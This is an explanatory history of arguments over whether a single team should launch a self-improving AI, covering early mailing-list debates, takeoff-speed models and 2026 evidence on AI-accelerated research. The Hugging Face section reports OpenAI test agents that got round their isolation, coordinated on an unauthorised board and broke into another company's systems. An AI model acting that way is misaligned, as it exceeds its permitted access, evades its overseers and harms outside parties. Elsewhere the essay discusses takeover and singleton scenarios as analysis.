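# Unilateral development of advanced AI by single teams, and calls for restraint

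## What was the dispute about, and who took part?

Unilateral development of advanced AI means one team building and starting a machine more intelligent than people without the agreement of the people it will affect. Companies, researchers and governments argue about this today, but the debate took shape in the late 1990s and early 2000s on two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. Many members expected such a machine within a few decades, and they disagreed over whether it would be right for a small group to switch it on. Some wanted to slow, license or stop the work. Others held that any restraint would only leave the technology to worse builders.

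The dispute sharpened in September 2000, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, was little more than a month old. Natasha Vita-More, a well-known Extropian, asked on the list whether the institute meant to do research or to exercise a belief system. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, replied for the founders, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Later that month, another list member, Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, proposed that nobody build AIs by evolutionary methods until people could copy their own minds into computers. He soon wrote about using force against laboratories that went ahead.

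Leitl's quarrel with the Institute was partly about method. In an evolutionary program, many variants compete and the best performers survive, so nobody designs the result or needs to understand it. He asked the founders to reconsider whether they would end up with what they meant to build. The Institute's director, Brian Atkins (2000), replied in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that they had no plans then to use evolutionary programming. The two sides also disagreed about dates. Leitl saw no relevant threat for another two or three decades, while Yudkowsky was aiming for 2010. Both sides believed that an AI able to improve itself could get beyond anyone's control.

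### The ideas they argued with

That belief goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would therefore design better machines than people could, those machines would design even better ones, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" for the expected upheaval in a 1993 essay. When the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of it on the Extropians list five years later, Vinge reduced his idea to two propositions: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and progress after that point would be harder to understand than any before it. Hanson complained, in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), that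 this amounted to saying that big changes will come when superhumans do. The complaint was fair, and it matters for the question of a single team because that question depends largely on how fast the change would go, which Vinge had left out of his definition.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He expected a hard takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for outsiders to respond. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Institute's book-length design document, put the length of that rise at days or hours. Leitl wondered what would happen if it took five minutes, in a line that J. R. Molloy (2000) quoted back at him on the list. Yudkowsky defended the assumption partly as engineer's caution. He argued that someone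 forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume few cars, but someone designing the bridge should assume too many, most of them heavy trucks. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, which is a forecast and so needs a kind of evidence that a safety margin does not.

Many people disputed the forecast. In a message that Leitl (2000) answered in October, Yudkowsky recalled defending self-enhancement alone against "legions of Hansonians". Hanson's 1998 argument was about growth rates. If computers came to dominate the economy and their total power kept growing at its then-current pace, the economy would double every two years or so, which is very fast by historical standards but not a matter of days. Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, disputed the self-improvement loop itself. He argued that a smarter brain is also more complicated, and that if complexity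 grows faster than intelligence, each improvement becomes harder for the improved mind to find, until progress stops. Nobody in 2000 could settle this by measurement. Vinge, offering odds that he called foolish, ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely and no Singularity at all as second, since programmers might never master the complexity of their own software. However, his hard takeoff would arise from finely distributed systems, which are not obviously something a single laboratory would launch.

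Friendly AI was the Institute's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Yudkowsky did not see this as a list of prohibitions. He thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he focused on designing an AI with the goal of learning what they had been trying to teach it and correcting their mistakes.

Leitl preferred uploading, which means running a scanned human mind on a computer. An upload can improve itself too, but it starts as a person. In a 2000 exchange with Samantha Atkins, *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he reasoned that one could expect compassion to survive at least the first few steps of self-improvement, and that those steps would probably be less violent.

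In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had already defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought the most likely cause was nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom. He saw AI chiefly as the way to prevent such a disaster, which largely explains why he found calls for delay so alarming.

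### What the Singularity Institute set out to do

Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, before there was an Institute to carry it out. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI but preferred 2005, because he wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. At that stage he thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, and he proposed an open-source effort with a whole AI industry around it. He also told supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded.

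Within the year Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the single team. A note he added after the founding described three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design without open-source methods. He credited the change to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to his paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He had announced its second version on the list in May with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). The plan for a small team, which was at the centre of the dispute, was therefore recent and rested on a theory rather than a working program. He kept the older plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

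Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On its tax form they gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the Institute gained charitable status in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly, by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI of more than human intelligence. The Institute was also beginning to promote the idea of Friendly AI to other projects, so it had some plan in case somebody else built such an AI first.

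The Institute kept the purpose stated on its tax form until 2007. By then Reason (2007), the American libertarian magazine, was reporting that the Institute's chief goal was to ensure that any superhuman AI that eventually appeared would be friendly, which makes the Institute sound more like a watchdog than a builder. The Institute's new official purpose still began with developing such an AI, but now included fostering a wider research community. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

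### The two lists

The Extropians list formed around the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation led by the philosopher Max More. Members discussed freezing the dead for later revival, longer lives, space colonies, nanotechnology, AI and cryptography, mostly with enthusiasm. Their politics were strongly libertarian. Giulio Prisco, a member since the 1990s, quotes More's founding principles in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*: "Coercively suppressing bad ideas can be as dangerous as the bad ideas themselves."

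Anyone who proposed restraint in such company started at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, could object to coercion by appealing to common ground: "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope". Leitl was part of this culture too, and said in October that the logic of the debate had driven him to a position he would once never have dreamed of holding.

SL4 was Yudkowsky's own mailing list, and its first message went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a future technology is. A former subscriber recalls, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't reason coherently about ideas too many levels above what they already knew, and split the new list off for those who could. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told newcomers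 that he moderated SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that he favoured advanced topics over going through the basics again. Such a rule keeps a discussion moving, but it probably also left fewer people on the list who doubted the premises.

Much of this talk survives. Prisco points to a volunteer archive of Extropians messages from 1996 to 2003 and an official one that begins in October 2003. Finney explained in 2006 that much of the early discussion was lost because the list had at first been almost secretive about its archives. Surviving SL4 messages date back to at least the spring of 2000. Members of both lists quoted one another line by line, so a reply often preserves whichever part of the earlier message the replier wanted to attack.

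### Who took part

Yudkowsky was twenty when he announced that he was there to build the superintelligence. He was the Institute's research fellow and wrote its founding papers. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was its director. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, was also on the lists and was working on an AI of his own. He became the Institute's director of research in 2007.

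Among the critics, Leitl wrote from a university address in Munich and listed molecular circuitry as his main interest. Samantha Atkins, an Extropians member, rejected Leitl's talk of force but wanted researchers and the wider public to share a vision of where the technology was going. Later, in June 2006, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was arguing with Yudkowsky on SL4 over whether training an AI by examples and rewards had a general flaw (Hibbard 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*).

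Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, doubted that the takeoff would be so fast. So did Finney, who had helped develop the encryption program PGP and later received the first Bitcoin transaction. Bostrom contributed a scenario based on nanotechnology and uploads to the 1998 discussion. He later led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Anders Sandberg, another regular on the Extropians list, joined him.

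More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky were still debating one another online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account by a participant in the old list who openly takes the pro-AI side. In the debate, More stressed the lives that ageing will take if nobody builds advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who had once promised to build it, argued that everyone would die if anyone did.

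### Error, self-interest and the right to decide

People may distrust a lone team because they fear it will make a mistake, because they fear it will serve its own interests, or because they think it has no right to decide for others. Later writers often merge these worries, which call for different remedies. More time and testing might reduce mistakes, but the team would still not have anyone's permission. A worldwide vote could give it permission without correcting any errors in the design.

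When Leitl suggested finding brilliant but disturbed people early and locking them up, Samantha Atkins replied that people who are not sick at all sometimes make extremely dangerous decisions. Yudkowsky's own earlier view is the best example of how someone could make such a mistake without bad motives. In 2004 he acknowledged on SL4, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had been wrong to think superintelligences were inevitably benevolent. Timelines places his change of view between 2000 and 2003, so he probably still held the old one when he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*. A team acting on that belief would have seen little reason to work on the AI's goals.

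Yudkowsky also feared early on that other builders would be self-serving. In March 1999, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he worried that the first person to become more than human might run amok, and named two list members who concerned him. He exempted himself and the man he was writing to, on the grounds that neither would do anything irrevocable before they were wise enough. Two years later, he wrote in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* that people habitually overestimate their own trustworthiness relative to that of others. By that standard, his 1999 exemption carries very little weight. Goertzel worried about evil humans using AI, but was not greatly concerned that it would turn evil of its own accord.

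A separate objection concerns the right to decide, and it would apply even to a competent and selfless team. Leitl came close to it in June 2002, when Yudkowsky said that a seed AI need not belong to its makers. Leitl answered, "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours", and said it would not be his own. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, replied that causing an AI to exist is not the same as setting a personal stamp on it, and that any other sufficiently competent group might produce exactly the same result. This is a good answer to the fear of favouritism, but it does not address the complaint that nobody asked Leitl, who would have no part in choosing the result even if it were the same whoever built the AI.

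In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky raised the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it somewhat moot because word of the Singularity would reach everyone eventually. However, people can hear of a plan without consenting to it. Samantha Atkins made a related point to Leitl, who wanted to use state power to cut off the most dangerous lines of research for a limited time. She wrote that doing this without popular support was itself dangerous. She was arguing from the likely consequences, but Leitl's plan also raises the question of who has the right to decide, since whoever forbids a launch is deciding for everybody else too.

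## Why would one team's launch decide the outcome for everyone?

The complaint that nobody had asked Leitl would matter little if he could have ignored the result. People can ignore most research projects. If a team writes a bad chess program, players use a different one and rival programmers learn from the mistake. Those who expected a self-improving AI to be different started from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each improved AI is better at making the next improvement. They argued that whoever set this off first would speed up while everyone else still worked at human pace, until no rival could catch up. The first system could then prevent anyone from building a second, and everyone would be subject to its goals, whether its builders had chosen them well or got them wrong.

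Any of these steps could fail. Research might get harder more quickly than the AI gets better at it, as Finney argued in 2000. Rivals might copy the leader's ideas almost as soon as they appear. And a big lead in AI might not give its owner much power over people who have armies, courts and control of the electricity supply.

### A world with a single decision-maker

Bostrom called the end state a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the decision-maker must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and must have effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

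A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that everyone came to follow because doing so benefited them. A singleton could contain many kinds of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that hardly anyone noticed it.

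Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, because it could stop arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. The great drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A badly governed country usually loses ground to its neighbours, some of its people leave, and those who stay can copy what works elsewhere. A world under a singleton has no neighbours, so it can't recover in these ways. Bostrom also thought that good enough surveillance could make a singleton permanent, so an early mistake might never be undone.

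People could create a singleton gradually and by broad agreement, perhaps after a frightening catastrophe, but the fear about a lone AI team is that it could create one much faster. In Bostrom's account, one group gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up. He later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A company can have the best AI in the world and make a fortune from it with a far smaller lead.

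### How much is a month's lead worth?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a lead would become decisive. Suppose a project's ability to do AI research, I, grows according to dI/dt = k·I^a, where k sets the general pace and a describes how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. Two identical projects start at I = 1 with k = 0.1 per month, one of them a month before the other.

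| Exponent | Leader and follower in the leader's month 9 | In month 9.9 | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 10 and 5 | 100 and about 9 | grows ever faster |
| a = 1 | 2.46 and 2.23 | 2.69 and 2.44 | stays at 1.105 |
| a = 0.5 | 2.10 and 1.96 | 2.24 and 2.09 | shrinks towards 1 |

With a = 2 the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which goes to infinity in month 10. No real project can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but by then the leader may be far ahead. With a = 1 both projects grow exponentially, like money at compound interest. With a = 0.5 each gain makes the next gain of the same percentage harder, so the early start matters less and less.

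In all three cases the follower reaches each level exactly one month after the leader, but the cases differ in how much the leader can do with that month. So "no rival catches up" means that the leader can use its one-month lead to stop the rival, which is plausible when the leader is eleven times as able but implausible when it is ten per cent better. A steeper curve also means that each team gains more by starting first, an incentive that formal race models examine.

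Leaks reduce the leader's advantage. If the follower can copy everything the leader knows a quarter of a month later, then with a = 2 its ability in month 9.9 is about 29 instead of 9, though the gap is still widening. With a = 1, the same copying cuts the leader's advantage to about 2.5 per cent and keeps it there. If the leader has a better method, with k = 0.12 against the follower's 0.1, it pulls steadily ahead even with a = 1, and after three years it is more than twice as able. Most of the disagreement about a lone team is over the size of a and how far ideas leak between projects.

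### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson doubted both points early on. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, which he preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he suggested that progress in AI depends on lots of little insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. Yudkowsky was counting on a few big ones. Another list member, John Clark, asked what would happen if a billion small insights were needed but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why it should rise so much.

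Ten years later Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to build tools for improving its own tools. It would keep the improvements to itself until it could suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

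The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 building a set of computer tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have foreseen such an important technology so well, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

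Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete because it improved the tools but not the brains using them. In his account, the same had been true throughout history. Evolution produced better animals without the animals redesigning evolution, and scientists produced better technology without redesigning their own brains. Progress had been roughly exponential even with constant brains, and he saw no reason for progress to stay on the same curve if the researchers themselves improved with every round.

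Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between collecting interest on a bond and reinvesting it. He thought a self-improving system would either fizzle out because its improvements failed to yield further ones, or go "FOOM", his word for an explosive rise. Steady growth in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In the model above, this is the case a = 1, a single point between two very different regions. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could calculate the real curve, since it would have too many sudden jumps. An AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent more computers, and either step alone could turn a slow process into a fast one.

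Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive because anyone can get runaway growth in a model by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the total usually still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He expected such a jump sometime in the next century, to growth a hundred or a thousand times as fast, but he thought the transition would take several years and involve the whole world economy.

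Yudkowsky had long assumed that one group creates one mind, and in 2008 he gave a technical reason why the gains would stay inside one project. AI programs of the time shared almost nothing that they had learned. If two programs of different design had both learned about apples, they would have stored the knowledge in incompatible forms. It would therefore be much easier for an AI to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to another.

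Hanson replied that this is how young technologies look. They begin with a wide variety of designs and then converge on a standard, after which firms can borrow from one another. He thought people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share improvements. As evidence, he pointed out that farming and industry had left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

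They also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Hanson wanted people to test a theory on nearby cases, where data are plentiful, before applying it to something nobody had seen. Yudkowsky answered that many theories fit the past equally well but make different predictions about the future. However, he named three outcomes that his view ruled out. The first was a self-modifying AI that climbed from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopped. The second was programmers pushing an AI smoothly past that level without setting off an explosion. The third was an economy of specialised AIs that traded skills and improved collectively, with no single AI better than any one person. Smooth progress up to average human ability, driven by researchers using huge amounts of hardware, would count against him "to some degree".

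Hanson wrote that most people who believed someone could build an AI to take over the world would treat the announcement of such a plan as an act of war, however benevolent the builder said the AI's values would be. He added that if Yudkowsky were sure of his view, he should push ahead anyway. That is a striking concession from a sceptic, because it lets a person who is confident act without everyone else's permission.

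### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Neither man foresaw quite how AI would develop. The leading systems are neural networks that companies first train on enormous amounts of human writing. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which now looks wrong. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of what humans had already worked out, and training on human writing is one way to do that. Yudkowsky did no better, because for years researchers improved their models smoothly by using ever more hardware, while the models contributed little to that work. This is close to the path he had said would count against his view.

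AI models now contribute a great deal to AI development. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI, sent staff into Anthropic, a leading AI company, for eleven weeks from August 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment very uncertain.

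This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that AI is speeding up the development of better AI inside a single company, but it doesn't settle how strong the feedback is. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so to double the overall rate of progress through algorithms alone, Anthropic would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast.

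Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter about equally, speeding up research two- to threefold takes roughly the square of that increase in effective labour, or four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore put the current boost to labour at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report.

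A tenfold boost that yields only a twofold gain suggests that much of the boost is lost. But the boost grows as the models improve, and naively extrapolating that compounding would bring superintelligence within a year. Whether a is above or below 1 depends on which effect is stronger, and one year of data from one company is too little to tell. A single increase in pace could equally reflect a higher k.

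METR also measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would need for it, before a model fails more than half the time. On METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the plot with much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pace is startling, but a = 1 would also produce a steady doubling time. If length doubles every four months, a rival one month behind can handle tasks about five-sixths as long as the leader's, and a rival six months behind, about a third as long. This fits Hanson's picture of fast exponential growth better than it fits a vertical cliff. The support is weak, though, because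 companies also kept adding staff and computers, and task length is not the same as research ability.

The models may also be unable to take over all of research. In one of the judgment tasks in METR's update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The research group Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train on the result.

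Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined the bottleneck that such unevenness can create. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Yudkowsky expected really fast progress to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, so models that write excellent code but choose research directions poorly may not have reached that point.

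The evidence about rivals supports Hanson's view much better. The strongest public models from different companies are similar in ability, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. The companies use broadly similar designs, hire from the same pool of people and read much of the same research.

Even AI self-improvement is now discussed openly, so ideas about it don't stay with one team. The magazine Foom reported that a leading AI conference would hold its first formal workshop on the subject in April 2026, and that the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the magazine that this was "unconscionable", because researchers were treating self-improvement like an obscure mathematical puzzle and not taking its social impact seriously.

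But near-ties today are poor evidence about what happens later. In the model, the leader's advantage in month 1 is about 11 per cent with a = 2 and 10.5 per cent with a = 1, a difference nobody could detect by comparing products. If the curve steepens, a lag of some months that looks harmless now could become decisive even if the follower copies just as well as before.

Comparing products is also misleading because companies have stronger models that they have not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, stressed this after METR's assessment. He argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could still maintain that, apart from one jump, progress had not accelerated. The internal models make that position hard to defend. The gap between two laboratories could therefore be much larger or smaller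 than the gap between their products.

An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, guessed at how much the leading companies were gaining from their own models. Its estimate of the speed-up is now out of date, but it raised a possibility that both sides in 2008 had missed. Anthropic's public models might be better at engineering than OpenAI's internal ones, in which case Anthropic's customers would be getting more help than OpenAI's staff. Some Google DeepMind researchers might be using Anthropic's models too. A company that sells its best research tool gives its rivals part of its lead, but it can stop selling the tool at any time.

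Anthropic already tries to limit what other developers can learn from its work. METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable precaution for a company worried about a race, but a project that was pulling ahead would also take it.

Outsiders therefore learn about acceleration late and with little detail. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of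 catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

So the competition looks like what Hanson described, with several strong companies and ideas that spread between them. But the work inside each company has begun to look like what Yudkowsky described, with AI speeding up its own improvement out of public view. The public evidence cannot yet show whether this will let one company pull far ahead of the others.

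### The break-in at Hugging Face

A company's internal work can affect outsiders long before anyone has a decisive lead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

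OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 of them got round this and worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

People on the mailing lists had usually imagined a definite moment when a team would switch its machine on, and had argued over who had the right to choose it. The break-in at Hugging Face involved no such moment. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, and Hugging Face had no say in the test. A rule that required consent only before a company released a model would have come too late.

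The incident nevertheless fell far short of the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared. The agents broke into another company's systems, as he had imagined in 2008, but they did not use those systems to redesign themselves to be more intelligent. Nor did they gain a lead too large for other companies or governments to match. The attack took days, and afterwards people were still in charge and had time to bring in outsiders and work out what had gone wrong.

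## What did the first calls for restraint say, and how were they answered?

In March 1999, eighteen months before Leitl wrote about attacking laboratories, members of the Extropians list argued over who should become superintelligent first. Yudkowsky wanted it to be an AI, and soon. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, because he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 but thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence. Because he thought time was short, he was not going to be picky about the kind of Singularity he got.

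A member who posted as den Otter found this reckless. On 25 March he wrote that a rational person would "delay the Singularity at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself", meaning until he could become superintelligent himself, probably by uploading his mind. The list called superintelligent minds Powers. Den Otter regarded every Power except himself as an unacceptable threat, because no human could predict what it would do. If war threatened in the meantime, he hoped to wait it out on Mars and continue uploading research there.

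Michael Lorrey pointed out within two hours that if everybody blocks every Power but himself, nobody will ever upload, so people have to decide whom they trust to go first. He suggested questioning the candidates with lie detectors and having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that the really dangerous people would pass such tests, and that even the kindest person might turn murderous after becoming a Power. He preferred a small group that would pool its money and transcend at the same time, though he had no idea what would happen after that.

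Yudkowsky argued that even a selfish person like den Otter should want somebody to create an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. If only one person can win, he said, everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else, and even a determined competitor has less than one chance in a hundred, but a benevolent AI could raise everybody. Later that day he called how the Powers would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and said the chance of good treatment was still about ten times the chance of all other happy outcomes combined.

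This is a good reply to den Otter, who had given nobody else a reason to support his delay, but it depends heavily on the forecast of war. Risking everyone's life on a coin flip makes sense if waiting means nearly certain death. The war did not come by 2015, and without it, waiting and improving the odds is a far better choice.

Billy Brown reached the same conclusion as Yudkowsky without appealing to war. If self-improvement was easy, he thought, an AI would advance so far so quickly that it would hardly care about its supply of atoms. If it was hard, many minds would improve together and no single Power would emerge. Either way, faster progress would save people who would otherwise die of old age. Bostrom replied on 27 March that everyone would die if an AI were even slightly better off using our atoms, unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical. Brown's argument did not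 answer this objection. It assumed that a powerful mind would leave people alone because they were unimportant.

In the same thread, Yudkowsky said he trusted an AI more than any human, himself included, because he could read its source code. He also predicted that if den Otter ever got rich enough to proceed alone, "someone would get scared and nuke his laboratories."

### Leitl's threat and Yudkowsky's answer

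In September 2000 Leitl volunteered to be that someone. He accepted that a single AI would win. On 27 September he wrote that the only AI that counted was the one whose self-improvement wiped out all the others. He imagined programs evolving in a worldwide computer network until the best were slightly more able than people, and then killing everyone as a precaution. He said he would do the same in their place. Samantha Atkins asked why such minds would bother, since they would soon be beyond human reach, and why they might not care about another intelligent species. She wanted people to act as though a slower transition were possible, because even a little more control over it might save billions of lives.

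Leitl wanted to delay evolved AI until after uploading, but he had told the list on 28 September that relinquishment, giving up a line of research altogether, did not work, "at least not sustainably". The next day he said that, to enforce the delay, he would "literally nuke individual facilities, if a convincing threat is present", and that this should be standard procedure for threats on the scale of Armageddon. He compared himself to the Peacers, who suppress dangerous technology by force in Vinge's fiction.

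Another member objected that this was the "artilect war" again. The phrase came from a passage by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, which den Otter (1999) had posted a year earlier in *Artilects & stuff*. De Garis expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who would build godlike machines, and Terrans, who would go to war to stop them. He expected the war to kill billions. Leitl replied that he didn't like where the logic was leading either, and that there must be a more constructive way out.

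Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was really sure he knew better than the people running the facility, who would have understood enough to create an AI and might have devoted great effort to making it friendly. He then described what he expected to happen: "One group creates one mind; one mind creates the Singularity." He said the dynamics of technology and intelligence determined this, and no policy could alter it.

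Yudkowsky had nothing against democracy where people must go on living and making decisions together. But he saw launching an AI as a one-time engineering problem, and thought the best available course was to trust the engineer. He believed politics and force would only reduce the chance of a good outcome. He said he would also trust people outside his own team if they succeeded in building an AI and showed a basic concern with Friendly AI. Within the hour he added that good intentions were not enough without competence. He wasn't enthusiastic about relying on the competence of whoever came first, but saw no alternative except to publish what he knew and try to be first himself.

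The claim about one group and one mind is a forecast, and Leitl shared it. Even if only one group can create the mind, other people can still use policy to influence which group that is, when it launches the mind and who inspects the work beforehand.

The argument that the decision is made only once seems to support the opposite conclusion. Voters can overturn a bad law at the next election, and engineers can usually strengthen a weak bridge, but nobody could count on a second attempt after a bad launch, which is a reason for more checking in advance. A patient facing an irreversible operation would normally want a second surgeon's opinion, even if the first surgeon were excellent. Engineers' expertise in building a system and estimating how likely it is to fail also gives them no special knowledge of how much risk everybody else should accept.

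Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he said that someone able to create an AI is better qualified than someone who merely has a bomb, but those weren't the only two candidates. His own record also suggests that engineers need someone to check their work. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997.

That afternoon Hanson also brought up Yudkowsky's comments from a week earlier on the EarthWeb, a scheme in which the public would make decisions through markets with growing help from software. Yudkowsky had distrusted it because people make stupid mistakes on emotional subjects, but now he trusted scientists because they were benevolent. Hanson pointed out that if people believed scientists knew best, they wouldn't bet against the scientists, who would then effectively run the EarthWeb anyway. In Hanson's view,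 Yudkowsky wanted to impose on people a choice they wouldn't make for themselves.

A few days later Yudkowsky said that before launching an AI, he would want its programmers to have watched its goals for a long time and checked whether it twisted their suggestions. It should give reasonable, friendly answers in cases they had left ambiguous, and it should have gone through at least one change of philosophy or design without help and stayed Friendly. If it was then clearly more altruistic than its programmers and understood altruism better, he asked, "why not go for it?"

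These conditions were more specific than anything Leitl said about when a threat would be convincing. But the team that wanted to launch would both design the test and judge the result. An AI that had learned what its programmers hoped to see might pass without being altruistic, and if it really did understand the subject better than they did, they would struggle to notice the failure.

### Dead researchers and a dead planet

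By 1 October Leitl was arguing that the risk of his being wrong was more acceptable than the risk of the researchers being wrong. If he was wrong, he wrote, the result would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen". If they were wrong, everyone on Earth and on any inhabited planet within millions of light years would die.

The weakness of this comparison is that it could justify destroying almost any ambitious computer laboratory. Suppose a laboratory employs fifty people and six billion are at risk. Counting lives alone, destroying it would be justified if there were more than one chance in 120 million that this would save everyone else. Only the restriction to "convincing" threats would therefore protect harmless researchers, and Leitl never said who would have to be convinced, or by what evidence.

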